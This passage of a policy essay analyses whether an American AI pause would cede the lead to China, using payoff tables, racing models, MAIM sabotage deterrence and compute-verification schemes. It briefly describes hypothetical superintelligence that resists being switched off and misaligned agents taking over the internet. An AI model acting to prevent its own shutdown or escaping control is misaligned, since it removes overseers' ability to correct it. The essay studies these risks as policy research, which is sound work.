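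China's response to an American pause would depend on why it competes. A pause should calm its leaders if they mainly want to avoid being dominated, but tempt them to race ahead if they mainly want to dominate. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, suggested the first motive when he told Global Times that Americans assume other countries will treat them the way Americans would treat others. Most governments have some of both motives, and nothing on the public record shows which is stronger in Beijing.

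China's response would also depend on how the United States pauses. A slowdown lasts longer if the United States tightens export controls at the same time, but tighter controls are what made Chinese officials treat Amodei's proposal as containment. Protecting the American lead this way could therefore make China less likely to hold back voluntarily. The pause would also have to be visible, because Chinese observers who believe, like Ma, that American companies will secretly keep going have no reason to respond to it.

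China could pass the United States without its leaders ever deciding to build superintelligence. A company would ask permission to train its next model, or just proceed, and that model would look only slightly more dangerous than the last. AI+ would give officials reasons to approve it, and no rule would require them to refuse. A series of such steps, at about China's present speed, could be enough to take the lead. This seems the most likely course if an American pause came tomorrow. To prevent it, someone in Beijing would have to deliberately decide to stop.

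### Will China's strongest models stay free to download?

In an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable (*The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*). Alibaba's decision to keep the weights of Qwen4-Max private fits this forecast.

Chinese officials still seem to prefer open models. In its commentary on Xi's July speech, Xinhua asks countries to encourage open-source work and sharing. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, presents Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 as proof of a Chinese approach that combines low prices with open weights, in contrast to the closed models of leading American companies. This approach makes most sense for a country that is behind, because free models win users from a stronger competitor. A company with the best model in the world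 could charge for it and would have more to lose by giving its methods away.

An American pause could thus hasten the closure that Fedasiuk expects. Paused American companies and other Chinese developers could then no longer learn from the strongest Chinese models. But closure would reduce the danger that criminals remove a model's safeguards, since they would need their own copy to do so.

### Signs of a real push for superintelligence

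Closed weights alone would not be enough to show that China has a national project, because a company might keep its weights closed for profit or to prevent misuse. Founders' talk of AGI is also weak evidence, since it helps them raise money and hire staff. Decisions that require the government to give up something it currently wants would be stronger evidence.

The clearest sign that China was racing toward superintelligence would be a decision to pool the chips that many Chinese companies now hold separately. A serious attempt would probably need most of the best chips in one project, leaving fewer for the AI+ adoption targets. Cloud prices might rise, popular services might get worse, and one data centre might grow much faster than the rest. Officials might also stop leading researchers from publishing or travelling, move them into a state laboratory, and protect its models as military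 secrets. Any one of these could have another explanation, but several at once would be hard to reconcile with a policy of spreading useful AI through the economy.

Real restraint would also cost Chinese companies money. Beijing could, for example, delay a profitable model because of evidence that people might lose control of it, or require DeepSeek and its competitors to publish their tests for extreme risks. A leader's speech about human control would be more credible after a Chinese company had lost money because of such a decision.

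## Would a Chinese lead be worse than building superintelligence too fast?

The answer depends mainly on how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence built in a hurry. If that risk is 5%, someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be half as bad as losing control should accept a pause only if it leaves China with less than about a 5% chance of finishing first. If the risk is 50%, they can accept a chance of up to about 50%. The comparison also has to include what an American victory would bring and the possibility that the race starts a war.

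### The case that Chinese dominance would be very bad

Amodei makes the fullest version of this case in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published in January 2026. He first argues that autocrats today are constrained by their need for people to carry out their orders, since people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be, and that AI could remove this constraint. Swarms of armed drones could defeat an army or follow every citizen. Surveillance systems could read all electronic communication and list everyone who disagrees with the government. An AI agent that had known someone for years could gradually reshape their opinions. AI could also advise a ruler on diplomacy, war and economic policy.

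Amodei doubts that other countries could defend themselves if one country's military had a "country of geniuses" and nobody else had anything similar. He compares the contest to a war between humans and mice. Repression and conquest together could produce a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most serious threat because it combines advanced AI, autocratic government and a surveillance state that already uses AI, including against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

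He doubts that nuclear weapons would be enough protection. Powerful AI might locate submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. A takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never produce a clear moment to threaten a nuclear response. Other defences, such as drones and better cybersecurity, would need AI about as powerful as the attacker's. Even if several countries had such AI and none could conquer the others, each autocracy could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to resist with.

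That last point is a weak reason to oppose a pause. China will probably have powerful AI whether it finishes first or second, and Amodei himself writes that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome there. To prevent it, the United States would have to keep powerful AI out of the Party's hands or force the Party to change. Amodei hopes that a dominant coalition of democracies could limit such abuses, but that would take a far larger advantage than a five-month lead. Most of the repression inside China would therefore happen with or without a pause, though a pause might add to the danger for everyone else.

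### Does it matter who builds an AI that nobody controls?

The main reply is that a superintelligence nobody controls is equally dangerous whoever builds it, so winning the race offers no protection. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, make this argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

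Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain why the builder's nationality might not matter. Whichever government funded it, an AI could harm people without hating them, by using up resources they need while pursuing some other goal. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because being switched off would prevent it from achieving almost any goal.

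The reply is powerful if loss of control is likely and weak if it is not. The earlier expected-loss comparison shows how much this matters. Suppose that a racing American project and a Chinese project each carry the same risk r of losing control, and that a pause halves the American risk if the United States still finishes first. As before, d is the loss from a successful Chinese project as a fraction of the loss from losing control. The pause is better if China's chance of finishing first is below:

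r / (r + 2(1 − r)d)

| Risk of losing control (r) | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 5% | 3% |
| 20% | 56% | 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 83% | 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 98% | 90% | 82% |

The thresholds for a 20% risk differ from the earlier ones because that example gave the Chinese project a 30% risk.

Expert estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5%. But in a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls losing control "highly likely and the default" if AI improves itself at full speed without human researchers.

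A forecast of the risk from AI in general probably understates the risk from a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that much safety research tests whether a model is dangerous, which helps only if the developer can stop when it is. Racing makes stopping harder and leaves researchers less time to learn from each generation of models before the next replaces it.

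However, a very high risk does not by itself justify a unilateral pause. The table assumes that pausing halves the American risk. If alignment were so difficult that the extra months cut the risk only from 90% to 85%, the threshold at d = 0.5 would fall from 90% to 50%. And if China were certain to finish first, an American pause would not reduce the risk. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares therefore has little reason to want America either to win or to stop alone, and needs a way to prevent everyone from finishing.

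### How bad would Chinese dominance be in comparison?

People have disagreed about this kind of choice since the first nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials who think this way would accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view during the Manhattan Project, when scientists wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes him as saying that it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. He set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million.

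The main argument for a low d is that extinction is final, while people living under a dictatorship may outlast it. Amodei's counterargument is that AI could make a dictatorship impossible to overthrow. If it did, the victims could not count on recovering, and d would be closer to 1. No past autocracy has had such tools, so history offers little evidence about how long one with them would last.

But d measures the harm expected if China finishes first with its AI under control, and finishing first might not lead to dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a country might need to be many steps ahead to dominate others, rather than just first to some level of capability. Suppose Chinese dominance would be 80% as bad as losing control but would follow only 30% of Chinese victories. If the other victories did no harm, d would be 0.24, and at a 20% risk of losing control the threshold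 would be 34%. So someone can find Amodei's scenario horrifying and still give it only moderate weight.

China's intentions abroad matter too. How a government treats its own citizens does not settle whether it would try to rule other countries. Democracies have started wars of conquest, and an autocracy may mainly want to be left alone. Amodei acknowledges that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of the Party's AI. He could reply that intentions change, and that nobody should have to rely on the restraint of a government they cannot resist. That is a good reason to fear dominance by China, but to some extent it applies to anyone's.

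Amodei accepts part of this. He ranks democracies with advanced AI as the next most serious threat after the Chinese Communist Party, and puts AI companies, including his own, further down the list. He worries about having too few "fingers on the button", because a government normally needs many soldiers' cooperation to turn its army on its own people, whereas a handful of people might be able to command an army of drones. He would therefore ban mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home.

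Katzke and Futerman doubt that such limits would survive a race. If superintelligence could overpower foreign armies, the company, project leader or security agency that controlled it could also overpower the rest of the United States. A hurried, secret project would give the public and its representatives little chance to prevent this. Rendall and colleagues make the same objection to Aschenbrenner, who wanted America to win partly to prevent lasting totalitarian rule.

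Suppose a controlled American superintelligence counts as a loss of 0.25 instead of 0, which makes it half as bad as a Chinese one at d = 0.5. With a 20% risk of losing control, the threshold rises from 20% to 27%. If the two were equally bad, pausing would never be worse than racing, however likely China was to finish first. Most people who value elections and independent courts would put the American figure well below the Chinese one, but it should still be above zero, particularly if the government had removed many of its own checks in order to win.

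### Could the race start a war?

A country that expects a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage may attack while it still can. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Neither attack took place. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about advanced AI in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. But players in a war game risk nothing by attacking, so the result is weak evidence about what governments would do.

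Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that China or the United States would start a preventive war. Many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might not end the other country's AI programme. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war over what looks like harmless computer research. But the United States did risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and leaders might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Taiwan and its chip factories add to the danger, because both countries already have reasons to fight over the island.

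War could also come through a crisis that neither government wanted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe three ways in which AI could weaken nuclear deterrence:

- Autonomous weapons could do great damage without clearly crossing the line that would justify a nuclear response, until the victim felt forced to threaten one.
- AI could help a country find its enemy's submarines and missiles, which would make a first strike more tempting. Even a mistaken belief that the enemy could do this might put nuclear forces on a hair trigger.
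- Faster military decisions would leave less time to notice a mistake or use a hotline.

Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so both sides might go into a confrontation expecting to win.

Suppose racing adds a 5% chance of a war that stops both AI projects and is half as bad as losing control. At r = 20% and d = 0.5, the threshold rises from 20% to 23%. If the war were as bad as losing control, the threshold would rise to 28%. Prasad and Welch warn that a pause could also lead to war, so only the extra risk from racing should count.

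### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of sabotage to deter countries from racing to superintelligence. A country whose rival is close to superintelligence is in danger whether the rival keeps control of its AI or loses it, so it has good reason to sabotage the rival's project. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from racing. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which either side could answer a nuclear attack by destroying the attacker. They think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

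The sabotage would escalate in steps. A country would start by spying on its rival's developers. It could then use insiders or hackers to secretly spoil a training run, and after that openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes on the data centre would come next, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI. To keep a small attack from growing into a war, governments would explain in advance how they would respond to each kind of project, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacked a site that only served ordinary customers.

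If MAIM worked, it would weaken the China argument. A paused United States would not need to stay ahead of China, because it could threaten any Chinese project that came too close to superintelligence. China could threaten an American project in the same way, so racing would be much less likely to end in an American victory. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a government project to win a monopoly on superintelligence because China could see the site from space and attack it. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because armies want the same dangerous abilities that would trigger the moratorium.

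MAIM is unlikely to work reliably. Each government would have to recognise when the other's project had become dangerous. A nuclear launch is hard to mistake for anything else, but AI usually improves in small steps, and Rendall and colleagues note that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A government could therefore wait until it was too late to stop the project, or act too early and risk starting a war over an ordinary product.

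Sabotage might also only delay a project. The researchers would still know their methods and might have copies of the model elsewhere, so the attacker would have to strike again, risking escalation each time. And Beijing might not believe that Washington would bomb a nuclear-armed country's data centres. Secretly spoiling a training run is a more credible threat, but a government that did not know who had attacked it, or thought its project had failed without interference, would not be deterred.

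### Is racing self-defeating?

Katzke and Futerman accept the main assumptions of people who want to race, and argue that if those assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous. They assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments are rational, want above all to survive, and understand what superintelligence could do.

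If all this is true, China should regard an American project as a threat to its existence and consider attacking it. Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which the United States might avoid that:

- China might not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing either, and America would have no reason to.
- America might keep its project secret, which is unlikely for something so large.
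- China might expect to win, but then the race would be close, and America would have no spare time for safety.

America would not stay ahead if Chinese spies could steal the results, but if the results were secure, China would have more reason to attack.

If superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage, the risk from losing control of it is also greater. Other countries could keep up with gradual progress or intervene before anyone dominated them, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden jump in capability, which is when AI would be hardest to control. And an AI able to defeat every army would be catastrophic if nobody controlled it. Even if the United States avoided both war and loss of control, the few people in charge of its superintelligence might still seize power at home.

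Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. People who favour racing usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. The two views differ over whether a country that races alone does better than it would if both held back.

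In another of their examples, a rational government could still choose to race. The United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control (d = 1), so building has an expected loss of 0.1 and holding back has an expected loss of 0.2. The result depends on setting d at 1. If the Chinese project also had a 10% risk of losing control, the United States should hold back for any d below about 0.44.

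Roussel and colleagues find that a trust dilemma is only one of several possibilities. In their model, two countries each choose whether to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the country wins, while pausing removes that risk but makes the country less likely to win. Suppose the winner takes everything, the countries are equally capable, and the race is as predictable as in one of the paper's settings. The paper's formulas then imply that each country should race whatever the other does if d is above about 0.39, and should pause even if the other races if d is below about 0.10. The trust dilemma appears only between those two values.

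The results change if one country is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries raced. When d is between about 0.22 and 0.43, the leader does better by pausing, even though the other country will race to overtake it, as the China argument warns. The leader's chance of winning falls to 62%, but the overall risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 6%. However, the model favors pausing because it assumes that a country that pauses can later build superintelligence with no risk. It also ends when one country finishes, so it leaves out the danger from the loser's project.

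*The Manhattan Trap* is most convincing against a government crash programme that aims at dominance. It is less convincing against letting American companies keep improving their models at the usual pace, and Katzke and Futerman say that the United States can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. Their argument also does not support a pause by the United States alone. In a trust dilemma, a country that expects its rival to race should race as well, so the United States would need reason to believe that China would also hold back before it paused.

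## Does the objection apply to a pause that both countries keep?

If the United States and China stopped at the same time and both kept their word, neither would gain on the other. In the lead formula, u and c would both be 0, so a five-month American lead would still be five months when the pause ended. An opponent of such a pause has to argue instead that China would refuse it, cheat, or join only after the United States had slowed down.

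People who want to slow AI make quite different proposals. The table shows how each would affect a five-month lead over one year, assuming China advances at its normal speed whenever nothing restricts it.

| Proposal | Who holds back | American lead after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral stop | The United States | None; China leads by 7 months |
| Pause by democracies | The United States and its allies | None; China leads by 7 months |
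| Pacing within the lead | Developers in democracies, by no more than the lead | 0 to 5 months |
| Conditional commitment that China rejects | Nobody | 5 months |
| Verified mutual pause | Both countries | 5 months |
| Shared ceiling at today's American level | Whoever reaches the ceiling | None; China draws level after 5 months |

Allies make no difference to the result because nearly all frontier developers are in the United States or China.

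### Who wants a unilateral pause?

Supporters of a pause reply that the objection attacks a proposal hardly anyone has made. Scott Alexander makes this reply in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. A supporter suggests negotiating a pause that the United States and China could both verify. An opponent answers that China would race ahead while America paused alone, and gives the same answer after the supporter explains the proposal again.

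The supporter offers the opponent several better objections and replies to each. The supporter admits that China might refuse, but argues that it has more reason than the United States to want a pause because it is behind. China might cheat, but each country could monitor the other's data centres. A pause might delay the benefits of AI, but people could go on using existing models. The two governments could also agree in advance on a "red line" that would start the pause and "green lines" for ending it.

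Alexander quotes Pause AI's call for a treaty and two other supporters of a pause to show that campaigners want both countries to stop. Yudkowsky wants enough major powers to say they are willing to stop so that none would be at a disadvantage. He writes that he does not want any country to "unilaterally cease AI research and fall behind". David Krueger, the keynote speaker at recent protests for a pause, proposes that company leaders first commit to pausing if the others do, then the American and Chinese governments do the same, and then other countries join.

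This is a good answer to Eric Schmidt and Bill Ackman, who assumed in 2023 that only Americans would pause. But Alexander's claim that "almost nobody" wants a unilateral pause is slightly too strong. Pause AI says it is "primarily" asking for an international pause, which doesn't rule out national ones. Some campaigners think an American pause would help even if China didn't pause, because Chinese developers would have less American research to copy. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to stop first and negotiate afterwards. The objection applies to these proposals until China joins.

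The most ambitious plans depend on governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers could build it safely. Its drafters accept that the United States would give up its technological lead, but they think racing would be worse. The AI Futures Project calls this kind of agreement Plan S.

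The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A, which is closer to a mutual slowdown than to a mutual pause. In its scenario *AI 2040*, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe a verified deal that bans runaway intelligence explosions and leaves a decade for cautious work on alignment. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that companies in several countries would keep building larger systems, but slowly.

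### What the companies propose

Amodei designed his plan around the China objection, which is why its second step lets democracies slow down only within the American lead. In November, he restated the third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, as working with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that his September essay had also asked Washington to act against chip smuggling and remote access to data centres outside China. The export controls protect the lead that a slowdown would use up, and Washington would lose that protection if it traded them away for Chinese cooperation.

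In June, Anthropic said a full stop would require major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify (CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026)). On 6 December, Amodei wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that he would support a truly global and verifiable pause. He thought such a pause very unlikely, especially a long one, but worth attempting (杨's *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (2026)).

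This support is hard to fully reconcile with his rejection of any pause a week earlier, because two of his three reasons had nothing to do with China and apply equally to a global pause. His position on China is consistent, though, because a pause that binds Chinese developers would not let an authoritarian state build superintelligence first.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that developers should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their two principles are that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes", and that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new threshold (quoted in Downes, 2026). They suggest measuring progress by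 perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text.

The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman want limits even for well-aligned systems, because a system far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control (Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits. He would be right if developers could raise the limits whenever they liked, but the limits could constrain them if they first had to convince an independent body that their safeguards worked.

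Altman and Brockman call their position "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make". The restraint would be mutual if Chinese companies also made the commitment, but if only American companies did, the China objection would apply as soon as they reached a limit.

Even if both countries accepted a cap on AI capability, the leader would reach it first and have to wait while the follower caught up. The 2023 open letter set its cap at GPT-4, which no Chinese model passed until May 2024, so Chinese developers could probably have signed the letter and kept to it without slowing down.

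A pause that froze each country at its present level would preserve the American lead, but China would have to accept second place until the pause ended. A common speed limit would let both countries advance while keeping the lead at the same number of months. But a fully mutual proposal can still end the American lead, depending on what it limits.

### How a mutual pause could still go wrong

The opponent in Alexander's dialogue does not raise the better objections. One is that American law could bind American companies long before any treaty bound Chinese ones. Congress can pass a law without Beijing's consent, so a campaign for mutual restraint might end up restraining only American companies. For example, an American law would impose Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days on American companies whatever China did.

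Congress could avoid this by passing limits that take effect only when China adopts equivalent ones and lapse if China abandons them. The law would protect the lead, but it would do nothing about the risk from American projects until China acted. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a year would find that inadequate.

A treaty could also collapse after it had started. If both countries stopped and resumed together, the United States would keep its lead in models. But if China secretly continued at a fifth of its normal speed, it would erase a five-month lead in 25 months. Whether the United States would notice in time depends on how well each country can check the other. China's chip production would also keep growing unless the treaty covered it, so the United States could end a long pause with the same lead in models but a smaller lead in compute.

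Amodei doubts that a halt would last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026). One commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* writes that the plan's creators also expect their treaty to fall apart eventually, so they want to slow AI only in ways that let alignment research get ahead. If a treaty is likely to fail, its value depends on what researchers learn before it does, and ten years without much progress on alignment would leave both countries about where they started.

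The remaining objection is that such a deal is unattainable and so can't serve as a policy. Amodei prefers measures that do not require everyone's agreement, including national regulation, export controls and limits on distillation. But the poor odds of a deal are a weak reason not to offer a conditional pause, because the offer binds nobody until China accepts it, though they are a strong reason to prepare for a refusal. If China refused, the United States would again have to choose between racing, slowing down only as much as its lead allows, and stopping alone, and the objection about handing China the lead would apply in full.

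### When would each country prefer to stop?

Whether a deal is possible depends partly on what each government thinks it would gain by racing while the other stopped. If each is better off racing whatever the other does, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, but if each would rather stop as long as the other does, they are in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, also called an assurance game.

The same two countries can be in either situation, depending on how dangerous they think AI is. Suppose losing control of AI is worth −100 to each country, dominating the other is worth 50, and being dominated is worth −50. If both stop, each gets 0. If both race and keep control, each has an even chance of winning, which also averages 0. Each racing project carries its own risk of losing control.

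At a 10% risk per project, the average results are as follows, with the American number first in each cell:

| 10% risk | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States stops** | 0, 0 | −55, 35 |
| **United States races** | 35, −55 | −19, −19 |

A country that races alone has a 90% chance of gaining 50 and a 10% chance of losing 100, which averages 35. If both race, there is a 19% chance that at least one project escapes control, and each country averages −19. If China stops, the United States averages 35 by racing and gets 0 by stopping. If China races, the United States averages −19 by racing and −55 by stopping. Racing is therefore better for the United States in either case. China faces the same payoffs, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and average −19, although both would get 0 if they both stopped.

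At a 40% risk, the numbers change:

| 40% risk | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States stops** | 0, 0 | −70, −10 |
| **United States races** | −10, −70 | −64, −64 |

Racing alone is now worse than stopping together, because a 60% chance of dominance does not make up for a 40% chance of disaster. But a country that expects its rival to race still prefers to race too, since a payoff of −64 is better than −70. This is an assurance game, so each country should stop if it thinks the other is more than 37.5% likely to stop.

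With these values, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game at a risk of one in three. Above 50%, a country does better by stopping whether or not its rival stops, because its own project would add more danger than it removed. But a country gains little by stopping alone. At a 60% risk, it gets −80 instead of −84 if its rival races, since the rival's project will probably cause a disaster anyway.

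The thresholds depend on how much governments value dominance. If dominating were worth only 20 and being dominated −20, the assurance game would begin at a risk of about 17%, and stopping would be better in every case above 20%.

A mutual pause is possible in both games. In the assurance game, each government needs enough evidence that the other has stopped. In the prisoner's dilemma, it must also expect that cheating will fail. Suppose a country that cheats gets 35 if it goes undetected and −19 if it is caught in time, because both countries then race. At a 10% risk, cheating leaves a country worse off than keeping the pause once the chance of being caught exceeds about 65%. People who disagree about the danger of AI can therefore all support a verified pause, but those who see less danger should demand stricter checks.

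Convincing only one government that AI is dangerous would not produce a deal. If American leaders believed the risk was 40% and Chinese leaders believed it was 10%, China would race whatever the United States did, and the Americans would then prefer to race too, despite their fear.

The deal might also eventually have to rely on fear instead of verification. Another commenter on *AI 2040* asks what would happen if someone discovered how to build superintelligence with so little compute that either government could do it in secret. The deal would then survive only if each government refused to build it even though the other might be doing so. In the example, that requires a risk above 50%, much higher than a verified deal requires.

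### Why a close race reduces caution

The risk is fixed in the payoff tables, but developers can change it by taking more or less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this choice. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each picks a level of safety precautions between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its precautions, and the fastest team wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's precautions, so there is no risk if the winner takes full precautions.

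The model also includes enmity, which measures how bad each team thinks it would be if another team succeeded. It runs from 0, if a team does not care who wins, to 1, if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. It is the same quantity as d in the earlier comparison of losses. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's precautions come to:

lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 0.5. The leader can then take precautions of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. To overtake it, the follower would have to cut its own precautions to just below 0.3, which would give it a 30% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, the follower has a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which has the same expected value of 0.3. The follower therefore has no reason to cut its precautions. If the leader took any more precautions, the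 follower would gain by overtaking it.

If the lead shrank to 0.1, the leader could take precautions of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster would rise to 80%. This is the best argument against an early unilateral pause, even for someone who cares only about safety. If the United States used up most of its lead and the talks then failed, it would have to finish a much closer race. Researchers would have to learn enough about alignment during the pause to make up for having to take less care afterward.

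The same model also supports a mutual agreement. If both countries could bind themselves to full precautions, neither could gain by cutting them and the risk would disappear. Lower enmity would also help, since a leader with a lead of 0.3 could take full precautions if enmity fell to 0.3.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also find that teams take more risks when they know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows its rival is close has more reason to skimp on safety. Inspections that revealed how close the race was, without limiting it, might therefore lead teams to take more risks.

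The model is too simple to predict the actual risk. In it, each team chooses its precautions only once, nobody can decide against building AI, and full precautions always work. If researchers do not yet know how to align superintelligence, even a leader with plenty of time might fail.

### Who should stop first?

Lifland favours an early pause, after which the United States would "try very hard" to negotiate Plan A or Plan S. He would switch to Plan B only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race. Plan B combines a slow American restart with other efforts to slow Chinese development.

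If the United States paused first, American warnings about AI would be more believable. Chinese observers who suspect that American companies want only their competitors to slow down would see those companies give up something valuable. In the 40% example, China needs to be only 37.5% confident that the United States will stop, and a visible pause could give it that confidence. China would then do better by stopping too. But if Chinese leaders put the risk at 10%, the same pause would give them the chance to race alone, which is worth 35 to them. It would persuade them to stop only if it also convinced them that AI was much more dangerous than they had thought.

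How much of its lead the United States would lose by trying to negotiate depends on how long the talks last. If it stopped completely for three months of talks while China kept its normal speed, a five-month lead would shrink to two months, leaving much less time for Plan B. A three-month lead would disappear. The United States would therefore need to set a deadline in advance and be willing to resume development when it passed.

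Krueger's order avoids this problem, because every commitment is conditional and nobody stops until the others agree. The supporter in Alexander's dialogue similarly suggests preparing a framework now, which both countries could activate after a serious warning. Amodei would also pursue talks while keeping the lead and the export controls. If the talks failed, the United States would be in no worse a position relative to China than before.

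AI would keep improving while the two countries negotiated. If Amodei is right about how soon misaligned AI agents could take over the internet, a long negotiation could end too late to prevent a takeover. China could also more easily dismiss American officials' requests for restraint while American companies raced ahead. A red line works only if both governments recognise that someone has crossed it, and each would then have a strong reason to deny it.

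A short pause with a fixed end date would be a reasonable compromise. A one-month pause would shorten the American lead by about a month, and China's response would give some evidence of whether a longer pause could work. Nothing Chinese leaders have said in public suggests that they put the risk of losing control as high as one in three, so an open-ended American pause would be much riskier.

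## Could each side check that the other had stopped?

The United States and China could each probably find a secret AI project that used several hundred thousand chips, but neither could be confident of finding one that used 10,000 to 100,000. Whether that is good enough depends on how much the smaller project could achieve before the other country noticed and responded. Verification can miss some violations as long as it exposes serious ones early enough for the other country to act, and often enough that cheating isn't worth the risk.

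### How quickly would a country have to detect cheating?

Breakout time is how long a country that left an agreement, or secretly broke it, would need to reach a dangerous capability. Cheating fails if:

detection time + response time < breakout time

Response time covers confirming the evidence, deciding what to do, and either restarting development or stopping the cheating. Suppose breakout takes 12 months and a response takes four, which leaves eight months for detection. If monitoring has a chance p of exposing the project each month, the chance of exposure within eight months is 1 − (1 − p)^8. In the earlier payoff example with a 10% risk of losing control, cheating was no longer worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time exceeded about 65%. Monitoring would reach that level if p were about 12%.

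| Breakout time | Response time | Time left for detection | Monthly chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 month | 11 months | 9% |
| 12 months | 4 months | 8 months | 12% |
| 6 months | 1 month | 5 months | 19% |
| 6 months | 4 months | 2 months | 41% |
| 4 months | 4 months | None | No level is enough |

Governments can therefore make up for mediocre monitoring by agreeing in advance how they would respond.

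The leader and the follower need different amounts of warning that the other is cheating. If China cheated at full speed for three months and the United States took another month to restart, the United States would still have one month of a five-month lead. If the United States cheated, China would restart from behind and could not catch up just by resuming. It would need another way to stop the American project, such as sabotage, so it has reason to demand stricter checks than the United States does.

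Breakout time also shrinks during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's work. It would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. But if both countries keep installing chips, and compute doubles every six months, a follower that began cheating two years into the pause would need less than six months. Monitoring has to improve to keep up, and in Gan's main example, after about 19 months it costs more than the countries gain from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

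The AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040. Judging by Gan's numbers, which are illustrative, a pause that long would probably have to limit the production of new chips as well as the use of existing ones.

### Which methods are ready?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that a company's declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large data centres are hidden. The paper describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be enough on its own: security features inside chips, devices that read data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence.

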